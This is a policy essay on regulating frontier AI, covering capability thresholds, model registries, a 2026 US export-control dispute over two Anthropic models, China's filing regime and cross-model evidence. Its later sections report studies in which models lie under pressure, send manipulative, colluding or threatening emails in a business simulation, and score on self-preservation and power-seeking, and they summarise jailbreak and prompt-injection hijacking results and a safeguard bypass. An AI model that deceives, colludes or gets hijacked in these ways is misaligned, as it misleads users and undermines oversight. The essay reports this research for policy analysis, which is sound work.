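The regulator first collects many models' scores on several benchmarks, or standard tests. It puts the scores on a common scale and applies principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this combination as general capability. In their example with 33 models and four benchmarks, it accounted for 69 percent of the variation in scores. The resulting formula, with each benchmark score written as a fraction between 0 and 1, was:

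score = 2.60K + 3.27S + 2.30M + 1.98P − 5.25

K is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. S is its score in science (GPQA-diamond), M in mathematics (MATH-level-5) and P in programming (HumanEval). The four have almost equal weight after adjusting for how widely scores vary on each test, so a simple average would give similar results. The paper also includes a simplified version similar to this average, which would be easier to explain to the public.

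The regulator then picks a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high is classed as having high-impact capabilities. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.993, as an illustration, but suggested that a stronger model would be more realistic by mid-2025. With GPT-4o as the reference, the class includes Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 1.108, but not Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 0.523. The EU's compute threshold instead includes Llama and excludes Qwen, because Meta used almost five times as much training compute as Alibaba.

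To save money, a developer would begin with MMLU-Pro alone and stop if the model scored below 65 percent. It would run the most expensive tests only on models that also did well enough in science and mathematics. The paper suggests avoiding any benchmark that costs more than about $1,000 or takes a skilled person more than three days to set up and run.

The paper also tests whether errors in the scores would upset the ranking. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points changed its measure of agreement by the equivalent of about 23 of the 528 possible pairs of models swapping places. This suggests that the ranking as a whole is fairly robust, but the positions of models near the cut-off are less certain. Mistral Large scored 0.942, just below GPT-4o. It could have closed the gap with 1.6 more percentage points on GPQA-diamond, or about three of the test's 198 questions,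 which is less than the standard error of about 3.5 points for a test of that length.

The method has two other limits. It measures general capability, as the EU definition requires, so a specialist model with one dangerous skill could score low. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve or are trained on the answers. The authors recommend updating the tests and the threshold every six months, which seems about right. In 2025 they proposed adding part of SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, but by February 2026 OpenAI had said that the test had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark.

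### OpenAI's case for capability-based rules

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory federal rules based on capability. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, argues in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI is starting to speed up AI research, that voluntary commitments are no longer enough, and that the leading companies still largely set their own safety rules. OpenAI wants common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents, with duties that increase with a model's capabilities and risks.

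Lehane also wants the rules to apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems, and to spare startups and small developers. A class based purely on capability fits poorly with that aim, because a fixed threshold of 70 on the vulnerability test would cover model B even if its developer were a startup. Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier. Congress could exempt small companies by adding a revenue or spending test, or it could use a relative threshold that rises with the best models, but either choice would leave out some models with dangerous abilities.

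OpenAI has an obvious interest in how the rules are written. Stanciuc (2026) observes in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. But rules limited to the largest companies would put most of the burden on OpenAI and its closest rivals, so the proposal is hard to dismiss as an attempt to crush small competitors.

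### Whether a developer can know in advance

The main objection to capability thresholds is that a developer can't know before training whether the law will cover its model. It can limit a training run to 9×10^25 FLOP to stay under California's compute threshold, but it can't ensure in advance that the model will score no higher than 69 on a hacking test. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still struggle to predict a model's capabilities from scaling laws.

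Most developers face less uncertainty than this suggests. Suppose B's developer expects a score of 74 and its forecasts are typically off by 8 points. If the cut-off is 50, the developer can be more than 99 percent sure that the law will cover B. If the cut-off is 70, the chance is about 69 percent, which makes planning difficult. A company trying to build the world's best model can assume that it will be covered. Tests on partly trained versions also narrow the range of likely scores as training goes on.

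The remaining uncertainty matters more or less depending on what the law requires and when. If the only duty is to let officials test a finished model for 30 days, a developer near the cut-off can plan for a month's delay. If coverage could mean a ban on release, the developer might lose its whole investment in training, and investors would want to know the odds beforehand.

Executive Order 14409 partly addresses this by letting developers ask about models in development. But the threshold is classified, and the government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate," so a developer may be unable to check its own model. Officials also reportedly prefer nearly finished models, which makes an early answer less likely. A published test like the one proposed for the EU would be more useful for planning. But the EU proposal's six-monthly updates would bring back some of the uncertainty,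 because a developer would have to guess how far the threshold would rise during training.

Capability thresholds are least suited to duties that must begin before the model can be tested. A developer needs to protect a model's weights from theft during training, and its staff may use the model long before release. A capability threshold can't trigger those precautions in time unless the law relies on a forecast of the model's capabilities. A training compute threshold can, which supports Heim and Koessler's view that compute should serve as the first filter.

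## Decisions on single models

A model-specific rule requires officials to decide on each model. In a full regime, they identify the model, collect the developer's evidence, test the model, decide, attach conditions, monitor and, if necessary, withdraw permission. In June 2026 the US government went almost straight to withdrawing permission for two Anthropic models, and the public lost access to one, Claude Fable 5, for 18 days.

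### From registration to withdrawal

Officials need a register to identify models. Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that the United States has none for AI models. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose that developers register their most advanced models before deployment. Developers would list each model's size, training compute, data, architecture, security measures and test results, and check the entry twice a year. They could group similar models into families and give full details only for the most capable. Registration would involve no license or safety standard, so developers would only have to prove that their entries are accurate. They would need a way to appeal fines and decisions about whether a model belongs on the register.

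A register can become a means of control. Hadfield would require commercial buyers to check that a model is registered, perhaps every time their software calls it, so that officials could use suspension as an "off-switch." Suspending a registration would then need the same standard of proof and right of appeal as withdrawing a license.

The law should require the evidence a developer submits to be complete and honest, including about failed tests. The developer should not have to prove that the model is safe until the decision. The developer should be able to contest a demand for trade secrets before handing them over, because officials can't undo a leak.

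The tests should be repeatable: a second competent tester with the same model version and tools should get about the same result. The developer should see the results and be able to request a retest by an independent laboratory, which should have security clearance if the test is classified.

The US government already tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that CAISI has voluntary pre-release agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and has carried out more than 40 evaluations with about 30 staff. It has no power of its own to approve or block a model.

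How sure officials should be before blocking a model depends on the cost of each mistake. Let H be the harm from allowing a dangerous model, C the loss from blocking a safe one, and p the probability that the model is dangerous. Blocking does less expected damage when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means:

p > C / (C + H)

If H is nine times C, officials should block the model whenever they think the chance that it is dangerous is above 10 percent. "More likely than not," the usual standard in civil lawsuits, would be too demanding. Once customers depend on a model, though, blocking it interrupts their work. If that triples C, the threshold rises to 25 percent. If the developer plans to publish the weights, nobody will be able to recall the copies, so H rises and the threshold falls. Nobody can measure H or C precisely, but the formula shows why one standard of proof won't suit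 every decision.

The law also has to determine who loses when the evidence is inconclusive or the agency is late. Under drug licensing, the company has to justify approval before it can sell. Rasser would put the burden on the government, so a restriction would lapse if officials missed their deadline or failed to produce an independently validated finding. If officials block a model under either system, its developer needs written reasons and a court that can examine the evidence behind them, including classified evidence.

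Conditions give officials an option between allowing a model and blocking it. Rasser suggests a patch and monitoring for a narrow flaw in the safeguards, restricted access and more logging for a moderate increase in misuse, and temporary restrictions for a high-risk capability whose safeguards users can get around. Officials should have to show that a condition reduces the risk they have found. On appeal, the developer should be able to propose a cheaper measure that works as well.

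Monitoring needs the lowest standard of proof, since a credible report of an incident should be enough to open an investigation. The developer can contest excessive demands for data, but an appeal shouldn't stop the investigation.

Withdrawal normally needs stronger evidence than refusal, as well as advance notice and a hearing. In an emergency there is no time for these. Rasser would give the agency 72 hours to review an acute threat, after which it could issue a temporary order, with a full written finding due within 30 days. Developers spend months testing their own models, but Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough because the agency would only check one specific claim against results it already had from the pre-release review. That seems workable for a reported flaw in a familiar model, but not for a foreign model that officials have never tested. The developer needs a fast court hearing,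 and so do customers, because a shutdown may hurt them more than the developer, who may not think the order is worth contesting.

### The June 2026 export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

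The government gave its reasons mostly through officials' statements to the press. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), former White House AI czar David Sacks said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic refused either to fix the bypass or to withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Other officials said that Amazon and five other companies had reached the full cyber abilities of the stronger model.

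Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that recalling a model on these grounds would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had first asked Anthropic to take Fable down within 90 minutes, without giving details, and that the company had never refused to fix a problem.

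The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as proof. A successful bypass shows that a safeguard can fail, but not that the model gives an attacker anything new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that all eight other models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack demonstration in Amazon's report. If so, removing Fable gave almost no protection against that technique. Officials could still reasonably have worried that a similar bypass would give access to more dangerous abilities. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome of its tests, but the government didn't publish any to compare them with.

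CAISI could have helped settle the matter. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked who did the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government had also helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Voluntary testing had produced evidence, but no procedure required the officials who wrote the letter to use it or to explain why they disagreed with it.

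On June 26 Lutnick exempted some trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back while Fable 5 remained unavailable, which makes sense only if the decision depended on who would use the model as well as on its weights. The same day, another developer said it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure to restrict its models.

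Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, after what he called an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked more harmless coding requests. DW reports that Lutnick said in a letter seen by Reuters that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks proactively. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research. Other developers can't tell from this private negotiation whether the same promises would be enough to get controls on their own models lifted.

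### Whether using a model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June 12 letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk of use by military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

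These private notices, called "is-informed" letters, are quick because officials don't have to publish a proposal and invite comments. The department has often used them to stop chip companies from supplying particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains. Kessler told the House committee that the letters don't need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that ordinary license applications need, and that no interagency review took place in this case.

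The main legal dispute is whether a person who uses a model over the internet receives an export. The weights stay on the company's servers, and the user sees only the model's answers. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But the department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. According to Mayer Brown, three official opinions between 2009 and 2014 also put remote use of cloud software outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had the power to control it.

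The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation, so access amounts to release. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreign national in the United States as an export. The government could also argue, as Rozenshtein suggests, that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as information needed to develop tools for cyberattacks. He considers the legal framework plausible on its face. But this argument better supports banning particular answers than banning all foreign use, and Lutnick's letter named whole models.

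The order's scope is also hard to defend. The regulation concerns military intelligence in specified countries, but the letter applied equally to a Canadian office worker and a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown finds a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence but no precedent for a worldwide license requirement.

No court has ruled on these arguments. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23 to have the order canceled, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Anthropic was not a party. Legion's lawyers relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorize executive decisions of great economic and political importance. Legion had dropped the suit by the end of July because it had regained access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls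 in Law360* (2026).

The government can therefore use the same power again. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company cooperate with the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's distribution.

A court that did reach the merits would look at the reasons the government had recorded. In Anthropic's separate case over the Pentagon's decision earlier in 2026 to label the company a supply chain risk, the judge called the government's supporting record "slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Some observers suspect that the June letter was part of the same dispute. Rasser argues that a proper procedure is necessary whether or not they are right. A published standard would at least let outsiders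 check whether officials had treated Anthropic like other developers.

### The rescinded rule on weights

The United States briefly had a class rule for exporting models. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended export controls to the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation. In June 2026 it imposed a much broader restriction on two models.

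The rule on weights had the advantage that every developer could read it before training a model. It would have required a license to send the weights of a covered model to many foreign destinations, but it would not have stopped foreigners from using the model on an American server. It would therefore have done little about the problem officials saw in June. As Just Security points out, a foreign adversary can benefit from a model's abilities without obtaining its weights.

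Like other rules with a 10^26 threshold, it would have covered the hypothetical model A but not B. Officials could name B in a letter, but they would first have to know it was dangerous.

Mayer Brown suggests that once the Commerce Department has identified the technical features that concern it, it could publish them under 0Y521, a holding category in the export control list for items without a permanent classification. This would combine the speed of a letter with the openness of a rule, and developers could check their own models against the criteria. Officials would still have to solve the problems of setting a capability threshold, and publishing one wouldn't settle whether access is an export. But publication would give Anthropic's competitors far more guidance than a private letter about Anthropic's product.

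### China's filing system

China routinely makes decisions on individual AI services. Providers must file a generative AI service with the authorities if it could influence public opinion or mobilize people. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice on completed filings, gives the latest totals. An app that only calls a model already on file goes through a simpler registration with the local office.

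| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 28, 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The regulator added 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). It publishes successful filings but not the number of refusals, so outsiders can't calculate a pass rate. Officials in Beijing had cut the average filing time to two months by February, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

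A provider needs two filings, one for the algorithm and one for the generative AI service, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*. For the algorithm, it submits basic details, such as its name and the field of use, and an assessment of its own system. McKernon and colleagues say that the algorithm registry exists mainly to manage AI's effects on public opinion. Hadfield describes a test in a 2024 draft security standard that requires a model to answer a set percentage of questions from a standard bank "correctly." A test like this measures propensity, so a model could pass it while being very good at finding software vulnerabilities.

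Filings officially cover services, although Beijing's officials talk about filing "large models." Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* counts 201 of these in the city, of which 109 are fine-tuned versions of models already on file, so one original model can lead to many filings. The devices a service runs on also matter, since Apple had to complete a filing to extend its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Live apps must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number, so users and inspectors can trace a product back to its model.

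Filing lets the government examine only the services that come forward, so it still has to police the market. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the authorities took action against more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The two official lists together had only 2,200 entries even in October, so if each product counts as one entry, most of the offenders were not on either list.

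### The Senate's plan to block releases

Anthropic objected to the June order but supports giving the US government power to block unsafe models through a transparent process based on technical facts. In September 2026, Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating a bill that would create such a power.

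Under a Senate AI bill, developers of the most capable models would have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The bill would also override state AI laws.

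A right to go to court would fix one of the main faults of the June order, but its value would depend on what the government had to prove. If the law let officials block any model that they "judged unsafe," a court could review little beyond whether they had followed the procedure. If the law required a written finding that the model added a serious risk beyond what existing models posed, Anthropic's comparison with eight other models would have been central evidence. The senators had published no text, so nobody could tell which standard they intended. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, also provides for emergency orders.

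The negotiators hadn't agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that by September 11 disagreements over how far to go were threatening the talks, although the bill was still the most likely route to AI safety legislation in 2026. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

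## How much models of similar size differ in behavior

A rule for a class of models works best when the models in it pose similar risks. If training compute defines the class, it has to predict behavior fairly closely. Compute predicts capability moderately well, but a model's honesty and the strength of its safeguards seem to depend much more on how its developer trained it.

### What "the same size" means

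Two models can be similar in number of parameters, training compute or benchmark score. The number of parameters is the weakest basis for comparison, because one developer may train a network of the same size on ten times as much text as another. Training compute reflects both the size of the network and the amount of text, and it is the measure the law uses. Matching models by benchmark score holds capability roughly constant, so it can reveal differences in propensity and safeguards, but it can't show how well compute predicts capability.

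For open-weight models, outsiders know the parameter count and can often find the number of training tokens in a release paper. For closed models, they mostly have guesses. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) relied on a website's estimates for large closed models. Its figure for GPT-4.5, about 4×10^27 FLOP, could easily be far off, since it is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch knows of.

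Anyone with access to a closed model can measure its benchmark score, but the result depends on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek reported, its V4 Pro was about as capable as US models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) used tests it had fixed in advance, some of them unpublished, and found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Models can also rank differently on a specific skill than they do overall. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on Epoch's capability index but did not lead in software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

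### How well compute predicts capability

Mertens and colleagues collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, the test of broad knowledge, corrected for guessing, and fitted this equation:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + b × log10(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The period term captures progress shared by the whole field, and the developer term captures any advantage a company has across all its models. The remainder is specific to one model. The estimate of b was 0.79, so a model scoring 50 percent would score about 69 percent with ten times the compute.

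Compute was the best predictor of scores in the equation, but it explained only 32 percent of the variation, while the model-specific remainder accounted for 47 percent. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute explained 45 percent and the remainder accounted for 36 percent.

The relationship was weaker among large models, which matter most for legal thresholds. For the 61 largest models from major developers, b was 0.47. At that rate, ten times the compute, which is the gap between the EU and American thresholds, would raise a score of 50 percent to about 61 percent.

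Even a single developer's models vary a great deal. After adjusting for release period, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much training compute to match one at the 90th percentile. Two models with the same developer, release period and training compute could score about 65 percent and 35 percent. On a mathematics test, the efficiency gap was 186-fold.

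Some of this spread comes from the makeup of the sample. Most of the models came from a public leaderboard on which 211 base models accounted for 770 entries, many of them fine-tuned versions. The researchers assigned each version the training data of its base model, so versions of one base model had the same recorded compute but often different scores. The sample therefore gives a fairly good picture of what a regulator would face if modified models counted separately, though it is a poor guide to how much the leading companies' flagship models differ. The study also left out ten reasoning models, but including them did not change the shares.

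The same paper attributes 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute. This figure is higher than the 32 percent because it comes from breaking down the scores of the best models at each end of the period, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, whose estimated training compute differs by a factor of nearly 5,000. A regulator usually has to compare models from the same year whose compute differs much less, so the other factors matter more.

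### The falling compute for a given score

A model is more capable than a much older one with equal compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that progress shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between roughly early 2023 and late 2024.

The least compute that any major developer used to reach a score of 15 percent fell even faster, dropping 50-fold from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made Minitron by shrinking and distilling a larger model, and the compute count apparently omits the larger model's training. The same kind of omission lowers the count for the hypothetical model B.

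Estimates of how much the compute needed falls each year vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists several of the lower ones, including Epoch AI's estimate that it halves about every eight months and a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that it falls fourfold a year. It also lists a threefold estimate from *The Price of Progress* (2025), but that concerns the cost of running models, so it adds little support to the other two. More recently, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* put the yearly fall at severalfold, possibly tenfold or more. The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

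For each rate, the table shows how long it would take for a capability that now requires 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, to require only 10^25 FLOP.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | 2.8-fold | 27 months |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 20 months |
| Epoch AI, upper part of newer range | 10-fold | 12 months |
| MIRI, median across capability levels | 16-fold | 10 months |
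| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 7 months |

MIRI tracks the least compute any model has used to reach a given level of capability. This is the right measure for a regulator worried about small models catching up, though it depends on a few unusually efficient models and on Epoch's uncertain compute estimates. A single rate of efficiency improvement may also be misleading. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that a new algorithm might double efficiency in a tiny training run and increase it a thousandfold in a run of 10^25 FLOP. Developers with the most compute would then gain the most, and a small laboratory couldn't assume it would get the average improvement.

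### Honesty and other propensities

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) is the clearest test of whether compute predicts propensity, and it measures lying separately from ignorance. Each model first responds under pressure to state a falsehood, such as a request to write a misleading press statement. It is then asked about the same fact several times without the pressure. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief the model expressed without pressure.

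In a study of 27 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families, the rank correlation between training compute and factual accuracy was 0.87, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. The correlation between compute and honesty was −0.60, so models trained with more compute tended to lie more. The scoring may explain part of this, because an answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts a belief the model holds consistently, and weaker models probably have fewer consistent beliefs. The result is still strong evidence against assuming that a larger model will be more honest.

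Among ten well-known models, lie rates ranged from 27 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. The researchers did not match these models by compute, so the gap can't show how much models of equal size differ. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 come close to a match because they share a base model and therefore most of their training compute. V3 lied in 54 percent of cases and R1 in 43 percent.

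*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 models running vending machines for a simulated year, typically with four competing in each run. Each model started with $500 and was told to make a profit, but was told nothing about honesty or collusion. The models could email each other, and the researchers classified an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat.

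Of 2,583 emails, 12.6 percent were misaligned, but individual models ranged from 3.5 to 38.1 percent. A model's profit when it ran the business without competitors did not predict its rate. About 65 percent of the misaligned emails contained false claims, many of which may have been mistakes. Where the model's reasoning was available, it confirmed a bad intention in only 15 percent of flagged cases.

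A model's rate also depended partly on its competitors' behavior, since the odds of a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high when the other party had recently sent one. The smallest sample for any model was 21 emails, and at that size chance alone would typically shift a true rate of 12.6 percent by about 7 percentage points. The researchers also did not match the models' compute, so the spread from 3.5 to 38.1 percent does not show how much models of equal size differ.

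Li and colleagues also compared the models by developer. Anthropic's five models averaged 15 percent, Google's four averaged 12 percent and OpenAI's three averaged 11 percent. The standard deviation between these averages was 2.2 points, while the standard deviation among one developer's models averaged 10 points. With so few models, chance could easily produce a 2-point difference between companies. In this simulation, a model's developer was almost no help in predicting how honestly the model would do business.

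Models seem to differ less in dangerous knowledge than in harmful tendencies. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) compared 13 frontier models. Their scores on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards fell between 0.58 and 0.74, probably because most developers train on much of the same public text. The models differed more in self-preservation and power-seeking. Alibaba's Qwen models that reason before answering scored 18 to 33 percent higher on misaligned motives than their non-reasoning versions. The comparison did not match compute across all 13 models, and the reasoning and non-reasoning versions may differ in post-training.

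### Evidence that better models behave better

Some desirable behavior does improve with capability. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests whether an AI shopping agent still makes the best purchase when a site tries to steer it toward another product. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. With little time to reason, the three versions of GPT-5.6, from smallest to largest, made the best purchase in 0, 12 and 52 percent of cases. Perhaps seeing through a sales trick depends partly on intelligence, which gives more capable models an advantage they lack on a test of honesty.

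Even here, size alone did not determine the score. All three sizes of the older GPT-5 scored zero. The largest GPT-5.6 model's score rose from 52 to 90 percent when it was set to reason for longer. Users can change this setting, and it does not affect the model's training compute.

*AgentPerturb* (2026) measured how much performance fell in agents based on ten models when researchers disturbed the agents' interactions. More capable models tended to lose less performance, but the relationship was weak and not statistically significant. DeepSeek's V4 Pro and V4 Flash were one point apart on a general capability index, yet on one benchmark, one model's performance fell more than ten times as much as the other's. This comparison matches models by capability, not compute. The results suggest that a regulator can't infer an agent's reliability from a general test score, although a sample of ten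 models can't rule out a moderate relationship.

### Resistance to misuse and hijacking

*HarmBench* (2024) compared models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters from six families on the same harmful requests, using several kinds of "jailbreak," a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. Within families, larger models were no harder to jailbreak than smaller ones, and on copyright requests alone, attacks succeeded more often against the largest models. Families differed substantially, which the researchers attributed to training procedures and data.

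The vending simulation showed the opposite pattern, with most of the variation among models from the same developer. The results probably differ because "family" means different things in the two studies. HarmBench compared small and large versions of a model, which a developer often trains similarly. Li and colleagues compared successive releases, and developers change their post-training from one release to the next. If so, a regulator can learn something about a large model's refusals from a smaller version, but should be more careful about relying on last year's release.

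The models in HarmBench are now old, but newer studies also find that safeguards depend only weakly on capability. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Hijacking an agent means hiding instructions in material it reads, such as an email, so that it does something its user doesn't want. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a highly capable model. The correlation between capability and attack success was −0.31, so capability would explain about a tenth of the variation, and the correlation could be due to chance.

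All the models faced the same scenarios, and the organizers hid the models' names. However, participants could choose which model to attack, and the organizers did not match compute across models. They also switched off extended reasoning for most models but not for Gemini. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an earlier competition, also reports little or no consistent relationship between capability and resistance to attack.

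According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that worked on the most resistant models in the 2026 study often worked on the weaker ones too, but attacks on weaker models rarely worked on the resistant ones. Officials could therefore learn something about weak models by testing a strong one, but they couldn't determine whether a strong model is secure by testing a weak one.

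### US and Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four US models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models. Agents based on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents based on the US models to follow a hijacker's instructions.

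CAISI did not match the models by compute, and the best US model was also more capable on almost every test, so the figures can't show how much models of equal size differ. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself. The results therefore don't reflect any filters on DeepSeek's own service. Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof of American dominance, which is a reason to compare it with CAISI's later work.

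CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had more mixed results for a newer Chinese model. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, and none of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved developing software attacks without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the US models did.

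The two most closely matched models in the assessment, the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored within about two points of each other on all seven tests of software, science and mathematics. CAISI ran both without additional filters, as anyone who downloaded the weights could. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of the sensitive biological questions than the other Chinese models, including V4 Pro, and appeared more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks. This is good evidence that models with similar capabilities can have different safeguards, although these two may have been trained with different amounts of compute.

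The comparison with US models is less even because CAISI tested their safeguards with their companies' filters on, while GLM-5.2 had no such filters. The results fairly compare what users can get, but they don't show how the US models would behave without the filters. CAISI also warns that anyone running an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

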